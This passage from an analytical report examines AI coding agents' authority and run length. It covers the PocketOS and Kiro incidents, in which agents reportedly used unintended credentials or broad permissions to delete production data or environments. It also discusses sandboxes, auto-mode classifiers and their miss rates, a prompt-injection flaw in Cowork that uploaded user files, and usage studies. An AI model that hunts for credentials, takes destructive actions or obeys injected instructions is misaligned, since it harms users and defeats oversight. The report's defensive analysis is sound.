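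Abdelwahab argues that agents need these protections because, unlike people, they often don't understand that production and staging are different, but the 48-hour window for volumes protects against human mistakes too. When he introduced it in an earlier post, he described engineers who wipe out production by applying the wrong configuration file, and he blamed their tools. The user who replaced a volume in May was also a person. Agents may make such mistakes more often or more quickly than people do.

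### Kiro and an engineer's permissions

At PocketOS the agent found a credential that nobody had meant it to use, but an agent can also do damage with access its operator gives it deliberately. In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending, reportedly stopped working for about 13 hours in one region of mainland China. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* summarises reports linking the disruption to Amazon's coding agent, Kiro.

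The Financial Times broke the story, citing people familiar with the incident. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* repeats its account that engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes and that the agent decided to "delete and re-create the environment". According to the newspaper's report, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, employees said Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. Engineers normally needed a second person's approval for such changes, but in this case they didn't need it.

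Amazon publicly rejected this account. It blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It described the event as extremely limited, saying that only one service in one of its 39 regions was affected and that no customer contacted it about the interruption. Amazon still introduced new safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production. It had told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting by default, but that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected".

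The two accounts are easier to reconcile than Amazon's tone suggests. The Financial Times reports that Kiro chose to delete the environment. Amazon doesn't deny this, and its statement focuses on the permissions that made the deletion possible. Amazon compares the incident to a manual change, but that doesn't settle whether the agent mattered, because an engineer with the same permissions might have looked for a smaller repair. However, the claim that Kiro chose the deletion comes from unnamed sources, and Amazon has not published a log that would confirm or refute it. The role of the permissions is better supported, since both accounts include them.

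A second incident is more sharply disputed. The Decoder reports that several employees told the Financial Times about a disruption involving Amazon Q Developer, a different AI coding tool. A senior employee said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention" and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is "entirely false". It had earlier told the newspaper, more narrowly, that the second incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. Both statements could be true if something went wrong internally but no customer noticed.

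The 13 hours are the reported length of the disruption, not of Kiro's run. None of these reports says how long the agent worked or how quickly it deleted the environment. It may have needed only a few minutes, with engineers spending the rest of the time restoring the service. The 13 hours at Amazon are therefore not comparable with the nine seconds at PocketOS, which are the time the agent took to delete the database. The disruption at PocketOS lasted longer than Amazon's, at more than 30 hours according to Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026).

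Even the length of a disruption is a poor measure of how serious it was. In October 2025, a 15-hour AWS outage took many companies' apps and websites offline, including ChatGPT. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon blamed that outage on a bug in its automation software. The outage linked to Kiro, in December, was only slightly shorter, but it stopped customers in one region from viewing their cloud spending while the service they were paying for kept running.

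Limiting an agent to the permissions of the person who deploys it, one of ServiceNow's lessons from PocketOS, would not have prevented either incident. In both cases, the person had far more access than the task required, and the agent could use all of it. Crane was entitled to delete his own company's database, and the Amazon engineer's role evidently allowed the change that Kiro made.

Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point goes further in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*. He argues that an agent in production should have its own account, with only the permissions it needs and its own record of activity. His company sells security products, but the proposal follows from the principle of least privilege. In the Amazon case, the engineer's excessive permissions would not have mattered if Kiro had worked under a separate account that could not delete the environment. At PocketOS,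 a separate account would have helped only if it had also kept the agent from reading the file containing Crane's token.

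## How sandboxes and automatic approval lengthen runs

A sandbox, like a separate account with few permissions, limits what an agent can do. It also tends to lengthen the agent's runs, because a developer has less reason to check each command when the commands can do little damage.

Approval prompts keep runs short because the agent, however capable the model, must stop at each one until a human responds. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) write in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that the restrictions in OpenAI's Codex often make long background sessions impossible.

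### What Claude Code's sandbox restricts

By default, Claude Code used to read files freely but ask before changing a file or running almost any command. Developers had to click "approve" so often that they could stop paying attention to what they were approving. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced an optional sandbox that makes many of these prompts unnecessary.

The sandbox lets commands change files only in the project folder and a few other places the developer allows. Commands can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that passes on connections to approved domains and asks the user about new ones. The operating system enforces both limits, so they also apply to any program that a command starts. Anthropic explains that each limit depends on the other. If the network were open, a hijacked agent could send out the developer's SSH keys,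 which give access to other computers. With no limit on files, it could escape the sandbox and get online anyway.

Without a sandbox, a developer who approves a test run may unknowingly let a faulty test delete their whole home folder. In a sandbox, the same tests can start without approval, but they can delete files only where the sandbox allows changes. The agent can therefore do more without asking, while any one command can do much less damage.

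Anthropic says the sandbox reduced approval prompts by 84% in its internal use. It doesn't say how many developers this covers or how it counted the prompts. The reduction for other users would depend on their work, since a developer whose tasks keep connecting to new servers would still see many prompts.

### How much longer the runs become

If an agent takes *a* actions a minute and a fraction *f* of them need approval, the average time between prompts is

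T = 1 / (a × f)

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent takes six actions a minute and 20% of them need approval. It then asks for approval every 50 seconds on average. An 84% cut in these requests leaves 3.2% of actions needing approval, so the agent asks about every 5.2 minutes. It runs just over six times as long between requests, although each command can now change less. This ratio depends only on the 84%, so it would be the same for a faster agent or one that asked more often.

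If prompts come at random, even an average gap of five minutes gives the agent only about a one in 100,000 chance of working for an hour without one. A developer who wants to leave the agent working overnight has to deal with the remaining prompts too.

### How auto mode decides

In auto mode, a second AI model, called the classifier, decides on most of the actions that would otherwise need a person's approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes which actions the classifier checks. Actions that only read, such as searching files, and actions that match narrow rules the user has set go ahead without it. The software suspends broad rules, such as one that allows any Python script, because a script can do almost anything. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, since the developer can review them through version control. The classifier checks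 shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere on the computer.

The classifier first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, it checks the action again with longer reasoning. Its input includes the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages the agent has read. This means that neither a plausible excuse from the agent nor instructions an attacker has hidden in a web page can influence the decision.

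The user's request has to cover the specific action. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and it tried to delete branches on the shared server. Auto mode would block this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. In another incident, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens, much as the agent at PocketOS did. Auto mode is also designed to block that search.

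Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The 17% figure is the most relevant to delegated authority, but the sample is small, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user said as consent. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside stress test with a miss rate of 81%, although its scenarios were artificial.

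At six actions a minute, the 0.4% rate of false blocks comes to one every 42 minutes on average. If each block ended the run, auto mode would be little use overnight, but the agent receives a refusal and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In March it ended the run if no user was there to ask. Now, according to Anthropic's current documentation, the blocked action is skipped and the agent keeps working. This change can lengthen an unattended run without giving the agent any new access.

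The default access rules have changed too. In March they blocked the agent from pushing changes to a repository's default branch. They now allow it to push to any branch of the repository it is working in, with some exceptions for sensitive content and release branches. If a pipeline automatically deploys every change to the default branch, the agent may now be able to alter the live product without a permission prompt. The agent could therefore have different authority in two equally long auto mode runs, one in March and one in October.

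Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the decision by comparing auto mode's classifier with human reviewers. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one approval prompt with a dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six commands that auto mode missed, so adding their judgement to auto mode would have helped little.

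The testers also became less careful over a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Developers protecting their own code may do better than paid testers, so the gap could be smaller in practice. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

### The same choices in Codex

Codex has one setting for what the agent can do and another for when it must ask for approval. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains how they combine.

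| Sandbox setting | Approval setting | When Codex asks | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Never | Never | Nothing, since it can only read files |
| Workspace-write | On-request | Before it edits files outside the workspace or uses the network | The workspace, and whatever else the user approves |
| Workspace-write | Never | Never | The workspace |
| Full access | Never | Never | Anything the user's login can change |

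The workspace is the project folder plus temporary folders, and network access is off unless the user turns it on. In three of the four combinations, Codex never asks for approval, so an approval prompt can't end the run. But what the agent can change in those three ranges from no files to everything the user can change.

Auto-review, Codex's counterpart to auto mode, keeps the sandbox and has a second agent review requests to go beyond it. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, so it had to stop for a person only three times.

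An agent taking six actions a minute would prompt the user every 2.3 minutes under manual approval and every 9.3 hours under Auto-review, though these times would vary with the task and the sandbox's configuration. The sandbox has the same limits in both cases, and a person would probably have approved most of the 713 requests anyway. Runs can therefore be about 240 times longer with little change in what the agent can affect.

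The reviewer can fail. It refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions, and Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead it. It also never reviews actions inside the sandbox.

### Switching off the prompts

A developer can get the same long runs by removing the prompts without adding any protection. Claude Code's bypassPermissions setting does this, and the option in Carlini's script turns it on. On an ordinary laptop, the setting lets almost every command run immediately with the developer's full permissions. Carlini used it inside containers, which the setting doesn't create. Anthropic says 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in this mode but doesn't say how many of those run in a container.

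The bypassPermissions mode can also weaken Claude Code's own sandbox. When the sandbox causes a command to fail, the agent may retry it outside the sandbox. According to Anthropic's documentation, this retry normally needs approval from the user or the classifier, but in bypassPermissions mode it runs without a prompt. A developer who wants to prevent this has to disable the retries separately.

Frequent approval prompts encourage people to choose permissive settings. Trębacz and colleagues found that some OpenAI employees let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox. One employee's configuration always allowed Codex to start a second copy of itself with no sandbox and no approvals. OpenAI (2026) describes a company configuration that permits only the read-only and workspace-write sandboxes, so employees can't select full access.

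Whether longer runs go with more authority or less therefore depends on which control people change. If a company turns on Claude Code's sandbox for half its developers and leaves the others with ordinary approval prompts, the longer runs will tend to be the sandboxed ones, where each command can do less. If another company starts everyone with Codex's default sandbox, and half the developers switch to full access because the prompts annoy them, the longer runs will be the ones where the agent can do more. A survey that combined the two companies could find a correlation between run length and authority in either direction, or none, depending on how many developers each had.

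### Credentials inside the sandbox

The main objection to treating sandboxed runs as low in authority is that a sandbox does not contain an agent with powerful credentials. The agent could use a token to change something on a remote server even while the files on the developer's computer are safe.

PocketOS shows how this could happen. Suppose its agent had been running in Claude Code's sandbox. According to Anthropic's documentation, sandboxed commands can by default read nearly every file on the computer, including those that contain credentials, so the agent could still have found Crane's token. If Crane had also allowed connections to Railway, which the staging task may well have needed, the agent could have deleted the production volume without changing any file on his computer. The sandbox would have worked as designed and removed just as many prompts, so an 84% fall in prompts is not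 evidence that the agent has access to less.

A list of approved domains can also allow more than its owner expects. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a flaw that an outsider reported in Claude Cowork, the company's agent for general office work. Cowork runs commands in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and must be able to contact Anthropic's API. The attack used a file containing hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. When the agent followed the instructions, it uploaded the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy enforcing the list allowed the upload because Anthropic's API was on it. Anthropic then changed the proxy to accept only the token issued for the current session.

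Claude Code can give sandboxed commands a placeholder instead of a real token, and the proxy swaps in the real one when a command contacts an approved server. This prevents the agent from leaking the token, but not from using it. With a placeholder for Crane's token, the agent could still have deleted the database, because Railway would have received a valid request.

A narrower credential limits misuse as well as theft. In the web version of Claude Code, Anthropic keeps the user's real GitHub credentials outside the sandbox and gives the agent a separate credential that works only with a proxy. Before adding the real token, the proxy checks what the agent is trying to do, including whether it is pushing to the branch chosen for that session. Codex's cloud version goes further with user-configured secrets. According to OpenAI, it makes them available during environment setup and removes them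 before the agent starts work.

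## Anthropic's study of agent autonomy in use

Long runs can come from tighter sandboxes or looser permissions. Finding out which is more common requires records of how people use agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on millions of interactions and covers both how long agents work and how risky their actions are.

However, Anthropic measured run time and risk on different data. It timed agents in Claude Code, its own product, where it can follow a session from start to finish. It estimated risk from its public API, which thousands of customers use to run agents they designed. In the API data, Anthropic sees individual tool calls but cannot reliably tell which ones belong to the same run.

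### Turns in Claude Code

Anthropic timed each turn, or run, from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and over several months the median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds.

The longest turns changed much more. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes around the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. A developer with typical habits who gave Claude Code 50 instructions a day would see a turn that long about once a month. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed roughly the same, so the near-doubling applies to a very small part of the product's use.

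The rise was smooth across model releases. If better models had been the only cause, there should have been a jump at each release. Anthropic suggests that regular users also came to trust the agent more and gave it more ambitious work, while the product improved. It concludes that models could handle more autonomy than users give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". Data from its own staff's sessions offer some support. Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

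The other evidence for an overhang is weaker. Anthropic contrasts the 99.9th percentile of turn length in Claude Code, about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a human nearly five hours. It warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because METR's is human time, but still treats them as a sign that practice lags behind capability. An agent that works seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes, so the longest turns in Claude Code could already contain tasks of the length METR measured.

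From mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests two possible reasons: the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from holiday may have switched from hobby projects to narrower tasks at work. The growth in users could explain the fall by itself. If regular users carried on as before, while newcomers doubled the total number of turns and gave Claude only short tasks, the longest turn in a thousand would become the longest in two thousand. The 99.9th percentile would then fall even though nobody's runs had got shorter.

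### Approvals, interruptions and requests for access

People gave Claude Code more freedom as they got used to it. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default at the time, so Anthropic thinks part of the increase may come from users changing the settings to match their preferences. That default has since changed on several plans, so a new user's first sessions would look different today.

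Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers check each action beforehand and rarely need to step in, while experienced users let the agent work and stop it when something goes wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

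Anthropic argues from these figures that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, and that what matters is whether someone can monitor the agent and intervene. This argument is reasonable for work that someone can undo, such as edits to code under version control, but much less convincing for fast, permanent actions. An approval prompt comes before the action, while users usually interrupt after they have seen something go wrong, which would probably have been too late to save PocketOS's database.

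Anthropic also had Claude classify why turns ended, using 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 human interruptions. Claude stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). It stopped to ask for missing credentials, tokens or access in 12% of cases, and to get approval before acting in 11%.

In the requests for credentials, run length and authority move in opposite directions. An agent that stops to ask for a token has a shorter run than one that finds a token itself and carries on. If the PocketOS agent had asked Crane for a token instead of searching for one, its run would have ended there, and he could have refused.

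In 7% of human interruptions, users stopped Claude because they wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing, committing or deploying the code. Such a user may have let the agent write code for half an hour but kept the decision about whether to release it. In another 17%, users stopped Claude because it was slow, hanging or doing too much. Those turns might have lasted much longer if nobody had been watching, but the extra time would hardly have been a sign of trust.

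### Risk and autonomy in a million tool calls

For the other half of the study, Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API and had Claude score each for risk and autonomy on a scale from 1 to 10. A risk score of 1 means that nothing would follow from a mistake, and a 10 means that the action could cause substantial harm. Low autonomy means that the agent appears to be following a person's explicit instructions, while high autonomy means that it appears to be operating independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged the scores in each. Some of the clusters with the highest averages were:

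| What the agent was doing | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Routine checks that a system is working | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records for users | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving containers of sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |
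| Hiding code that steals API keys in apparently normal software features | 8.0 | 6.0 |

Autonomy and risk vary separately, at least as Claude judges them, and the routine checks and the patient records show this most clearly. An agent that checks a system at regular intervals scores high on autonomy because nobody needs to tell it what to do each time, but a failed check does little damage. An agent that fetches a medical record does only what a user has asked, yet a mistake could reveal a patient's illness to someone else.

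Anthropic chose these clusters because they lie at the extremes, so they can't show how often the two scores diverge across the whole sample. When it plotted every cluster, it found only a few with both high autonomy and high risk. To protect privacy, it left out clusters with too few calls or customers, so a dangerous use by a handful of companies would not appear.

The autonomy score doesn't measure run length either. A routine check that takes a few seconds may still score 8, because no person told the agent to do it just then. An agent could also spend an hour following a long list of explicit instructions and score low. The clusters are good evidence that an agent can be independent without being dangerous, but they don't directly show that a long run can be safe.

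Across the whole sample, 80% of calls appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Software engineering accounted for nearly half the calls. Anthropic calls these numbers reassuring but warns that averages can hide the riskiest deployments.

### How much weight the percentages can bear

Anthropic's 80% figure includes both restricted permissions and human approval requirements as safeguards. Restricted permissions tend to lengthen runs, while approval requirements shorten them, so someone who knows only that an agent has a safeguard can't tell how much the agent can access or how often it has to stop.

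The 73% for human involvement is an upper bound. When Anthropic checked Claude's classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right that no human was involved, but it sometimes labelled a call as having human involvement when it had none. For instance, a person's message may appear in the conversation only because the agent is moderating or analysing it. At least 27% of the calls, or about 270,000, therefore seem to have had no human involved. Anthropic can't see what its customers do with an agent's output, so some of that work may still have gone to a person afterwards.

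Human involvement was also lower on harder work, appearing in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Complex tasks presumably take longer, so this is the closest the API data come to linking length with supervision. It doesn't link length with authority, however. Carlini's agents wrote a compiler with almost no supervision, but inside containers where they could damage very little.

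The 0.8% comes to about 8,000 irreversible calls in this one sample. How much they matter depends on what they did. Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer, which counts as one irreversible action, just as erasing the customer's account would.

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* would grade such actions instead.

The 2026 paper on insuring companies against their agents' mistakes scores each kind of action from 0 to 1 by how hard it is to reverse. Reading scores 0, writing to a file under version control 0.10, deleting something restorable 0.70, sending an external message 0.80 and deleting permanently 1.00. These scores are defaults, not measurements, and companies should change them where backups or approval steps make an action easier to reverse. On this scale, Railway's volumeDelete command would have dropped from 1.00 to 0.70 when Railway added its 48-hour undo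 window.

That example also shows why reversibility is hard to judge from a tool call. Claude could read the instructions and conversation that came before each call, but these often won't mention the backup policy of the service being called. Anyone classifying the PocketOS agent's call would have had to know how Railway's API handled deletions at the time.

Labelling errors matter more for a rare category than for a common one. If Claude wrongly labelled one reversible call in 250 as irreversible, that would account for about 4,000 calls, half of the 8,000 it labelled irreversible. If it missed many irreversible calls, the true number could be well above 8,000. Anthropic checked its classifications against internal data where possible, but privacy rules prevented its researchers from reading customers' calls.

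The study also counts simulated actions as real ones. Anthropic can't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades went through, and it believes that many of the attempts to steal data were security tests, so the cluster with the highest average risk may have threatened nobody. The sample is therefore a poor guide to how much harm agents could have done, and it probably overstates the risk at the top of the scale.

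The single risk score has a different problem because it combines how much an agent can affect with how bad the result would be. A call that could slightly inconvenience 10,000 people and one that could seriously injure a single person might both score 5, although a company would guard against them differently. Anthropic's security team separates more of these factors when it reviews a proposed use of agents. According to *Zero risk isn't the job*, the team asks what untrusted content the agent reads, what actions it can take and on whose behalf, and how far the damage could spread.

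A measure of reversibility would also be insufficient without a measure of consequence. The insurance paper gives reading a score of 0, so retrieving patient records would count as harmless by that measure, whereas Claude gave it an average risk of 4.4. Claude's judgement seems better here, because nobody can undo the disclosure of a diagnosis to the wrong person, even though reading the record leaves the database unchanged.

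### Why the two datasets can't answer the question together

Even perfect scores would not show whether the longest runs carried broad authority, because Anthropic can't tell which API calls belong to which runs. Suppose a sample of 10,000 calls comes from 20 long runs of 400 calls each and 1,000 short runs of two calls each, and 80 of the calls are irreversible. Those 80 calls could be in 80 different short runs, or they could all be in the long runs, with four in each.

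| | All in short runs | All in long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible share of calls | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Long runs with an irreversible call | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Short runs with an irreversible call | 80 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 |

In one case no long run contains a permanent action, and in the other every long run contains several. A researcher who sampled calls at random would get 0.8% in both cases. The real pattern is probably somewhere in between, but the published percentages are consistent with either extreme.

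Sampling by call also gives more weight to agents that make many calls. In the example, the long runs are 2% of all runs but account for 80% of the calls. Anthropic notes that its sample overrepresents work such as software engineering, where an agent edits files repeatedly. If irreversible actions are more common in short jobs, such as answering a customer and sending the email, the share of jobs that include one could be far higher than 0.8%, as in the middle column of the table, where it is nearly 8%.

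The Claude Code data don't have this gap, since Anthropic can follow those sessions from start to finish. It could score the calls in the longest turns and compare them with those in ordinary turns. But in the February study, it applied the risk and autonomy scores only to the API data. It also didn't break down automatic approval by turn length, so readers can't tell whether the 45-minute turns came from users who had switched off approval prompts, or how many of those users were working in a container. Anthropic recommends that the industry develop ways to link API requests into sessions while protecting privacy.

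Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* matches the length of Claude Code turns with activity on GitHub. It uses spring 2026 data from customers of Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. The median turn lasted one minute. The 99.9th percentile was 94 minutes, about twice Anthropic's January figure, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because Jellyfish rounds turns up to whole minutes and draws on a different group of users.

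In this data, the longest 0.1% of turns produced an average of 0.404 commits, or saved sets of changes, compared with 0.020 for the shortest 90%. They also led to about 11 times as many merged pull requests, which are changes accepted into a project. But the kinds of work hardly varied with length. Bug fixes made up 25–27% of pull requests in every group, and new features 22–25%. This similarity is modest evidence against the idea that people reserve long runs for more powerful agents, though a bug fix can be much riskier in one project than in another, and Jellyfish Research had no data on credentials or permissions.

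It also found that some long turns were mostly waiting. One agent ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish. Another resumed every ten minutes to check on something and produced no output. Both would rank near the top of a list sorted by run length.

A human was active for no more than 30% of the time in 83% of the longest turns, compared with 9% of the shortest 90% of turns. Part of this difference is arithmetic, since two minutes of typing take up most of a three-minute turn but very little of a 90-minute one. Low supervision by this measure therefore largely reflects the length of the turn, and it doesn't show what the agent could have done while no human was active.

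### OpenAI's figures for Codex

OpenAI has published usage data on a similar scale. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines how individual customers, organisations and OpenAI's own employees used Codex up to June. All six authors worked for OpenAI, two of them as contractors.

In December 2025, 2.1% of sampled individual users gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced human eight hours or more. By May 2026, the share was 25.6%. The share who gave it at least one task of an hour or more rose from 35.4% to 70.2% over the same period.

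Johnston and colleagues sampled 0.1% of individual accounts whose owners allowed OpenAI to train on their data, and had a small language model, gpt-5-mini, estimate how long each request would take a person. They instructed it to ignore the time the agent ran and any time spent on approvals. The figures therefore measure what people asked for, whether or not Codex did it, and are deliberately separate from run length.

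The estimates are rough. The researchers tested the model on 1,000 problems from the programming competition site Codeforces, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers. This suggests the model can tell easy problems from hard ones. But competition problems are short and self-contained, so the test is little evidence of whether the model can recognise a task in a company's code that would take a day.

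The share of users can also rise without any change in the typical request, because a user needs only one large task in a month to be counted. If 1% of requests are for eight-hour tasks, someone who sends ten requests has about a 10% chance of making at least one, and someone who sends 30 has about a 26% chance. Heavier use could explain part of the increase from 2.1% to 25.6%, but a twelvefold rise probably also reflects more ambitious requests.

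Johnston and colleagues measured runtime by adding up all the time that a person's agents were active in a day. On 11 June, the median OpenAI employee who used Codex had 2.5 hours of runtime. Employees at the 99th percentile had about 71 hours, nearly 88% more than in early April. That total is equivalent to about three agents working around the clock, but it doesn't measure how long any one agent went without a human. In the week before 11 June, nearly 29% of OpenAI's users had five or more agents working at once at some point, while about two thirds of outside users never had more than one.

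OpenAI's active hours are hard to compare with others because of how it treats waiting. It counts gaps of up to 30 minutes between an agent's responses as active time and excludes longer ones. A three-hour build would probably count in full if the agent checked it every ten minutes, but would not count if the agent produced no responses until it finished, even though the amount of work is the same.

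Johnston and colleagues don't report which sandbox or approval settings people used, which matters because Codex's settings range from read-only to full access. They say permissions may affect whether organisations adopt agents, but they don't measure them. They suggest that future studies may need to track the complexity of delegated tasks, runtime, reuse of workflows, the number of agents working at once, and output, but they don't include what an agent can access or change.

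The data on skills and plugins hint at how much agents can access. A skill is a reusable set of instructions for a task, and a plugin can combine skills with connections to outside services such as Google Drive. The share of active Codex users who used any skill in a week rose from 5.4% at the start of March to 26.6% in June. Plugins accounted for much of the growth, so more agents may now be able to read or change documents outside the user's computer. But the figure for skills also includes tools for making images and handling PDFs, which may not give agents access to anything new.

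Johnston and colleagues also sorted requests by subject, but their categories don't separate test environments from production, a distinction that mattered a great deal at PocketOS. The category "Environment Configuration" covers setting up or repairing "local, staging, and production environments, including credentials", so it would include both an agent that repairs a disposable test copy and one that changes the service customers are using.

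## The UK AI Security Institute's census of agent tools

The Anthropic and OpenAI studies measure how long agents work much better than they measure what the agents can change. *How are AI Agents used?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, has data on what agents can change but none on how long they run. It summarises a March 2026 analysis of 177,436 tools that developers had published for agents.

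The tools all use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard through which Railway now encourages its customers to connect agents. A developer wraps a service, such as a calendar or a cryptocurrency wallet, in a program called an MCP server, which gives any compatible agent a list of tools for using that service. A calendar server might have one tool that reads appointments and another that creates them. Many developers publish their servers publicly, so the researchers could examine the tools without access to any company's logs.

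The researchers wanted to measure agents' action space, the set of actions an agent can take in external environments through its tools. Action space is related to effective reach but leaves out credentials. An agent with a tool for deleting storage volumes has the same action space whether its token works on one test project or, like the token at PocketOS, on everything its owner can access.

### How the researchers sorted the tools

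The researchers searched GitHub for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star, then added servers from the Smithery registry and two popular lists. This gave them 73,338 candidates. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked the candidates and rejected any that were only documentation or unrelated code. After this and other filters, 19,388 servers remained, with about nine tools each.

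The model then put every tool into one of three classes. Perception tools gather information, for instance by searching the web or querying a database. Reasoning tools help the agent plan or calculate. Action tools change something directly, for instance by editing a file, sending an email or moving a robotic arm. The classes come from *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* (2025), a report by NIST, the US standards agency, on a workshop with about 140 experts.

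The model also classified each server by whether it gave access to a constrained environment, such as one company's API, or a general one, such as the open web.

For the stakes, the researchers used O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. The model matched each tool to a work task, and the tool took on the stakes of the occupation that does the task. O\*NET asks workers what results their decisions usually have on other people, or on their employer's image, reputation or finances. O\*NET records the answers on a scale from 1 to 5, and, as O\*NET's *Scales, Ratings, and Standardized Scores* explains, converts its ratings to a common scale from 0 to 100. For an average rating r, the converted score is

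100 × (r − 1) / 4

Scores under 50 count as low stakes, 50 to 75 as medium and above 75 as high. The two boundaries correspond to ratings of 3 and 4.

To estimate use, the researchers collected monthly downloads from npm and PyPI, the main public sources of JavaScript and Python packages. They could match only 3,854 of the servers, about a fifth, to download figures.

### More tools that change things

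Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, although UK AISI puts the starting share at 24% in its summary. Among servers from registered companies, the rise was from 21% to 71%. Over the whole period the three classes divided as follows:

| Class | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
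| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Developers have published more tools for reading than for acting, but users download the action tools more. Action tools' share of downloads over the whole period, 64.8%, is about the same as their share in the final month because the last months account for most of the total. Monthly downloads grew from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026.

Tools for particular programs and services accounted for most of the early rise, and tools that run code contributed a little. Most of the later growth came from general tools that control a browser or a whole computer, such as Microsoft's Playwright server. General tools rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of those downloads were of servers that could act as well as read.

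A browser tool can do almost anything a person can do on a website, but web developers commonly use one such tool, Playwright, to test pages they are still building. Some of the rise may therefore come from agents testing pages that customers cannot see.

Most action tools serve medium-stakes occupations, such as computer systems administration. The researchers found relatively few for high-stakes work, though these included tools for managing medication, filing taxes and navigating drones. Even in high-stakes occupations, the tools usually handle the less serious tasks. Medical tools, for example, process images but don't authorise prescriptions.

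Finance is the main exception. UK AISI, which worked with the Bank of England on the project, found more action tools for financial managers, accountants and similar occupations than their stakes would predict. However, the fitted curve relating stakes to the number of tools explains only about 3% of the variation between occupations, so many occupations must lie far from it.

The number of servers that can carry out payments is more direct evidence. It rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, or about 34-fold. Tools of all kinds grew 36-fold over the same period, so finance stands out more for what its tools can do than for how fast their number is growing.

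The researchers also ranked servers by what they call payment autonomy. At level 1, an agent can only view payment information. At level 2 it can create a payment request or link, at level 3 it can pay through a company such as Stripe or PayPal, and at level 4 it can send money directly, for instance on a blockchain. Despite the name, this scale mostly measures authority. An agent with a level 4 tool could still ask its user before every transfer, while one limited to level 1 could watch an account for months without asking anyone. Moving from level 3 to level 4 also makes payments harder to reverse, since a payment company can often refund a mistaken payment, but a cryptocurrency transfer is normally final unless the recipient sends the money back.

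### How reliable the labels are

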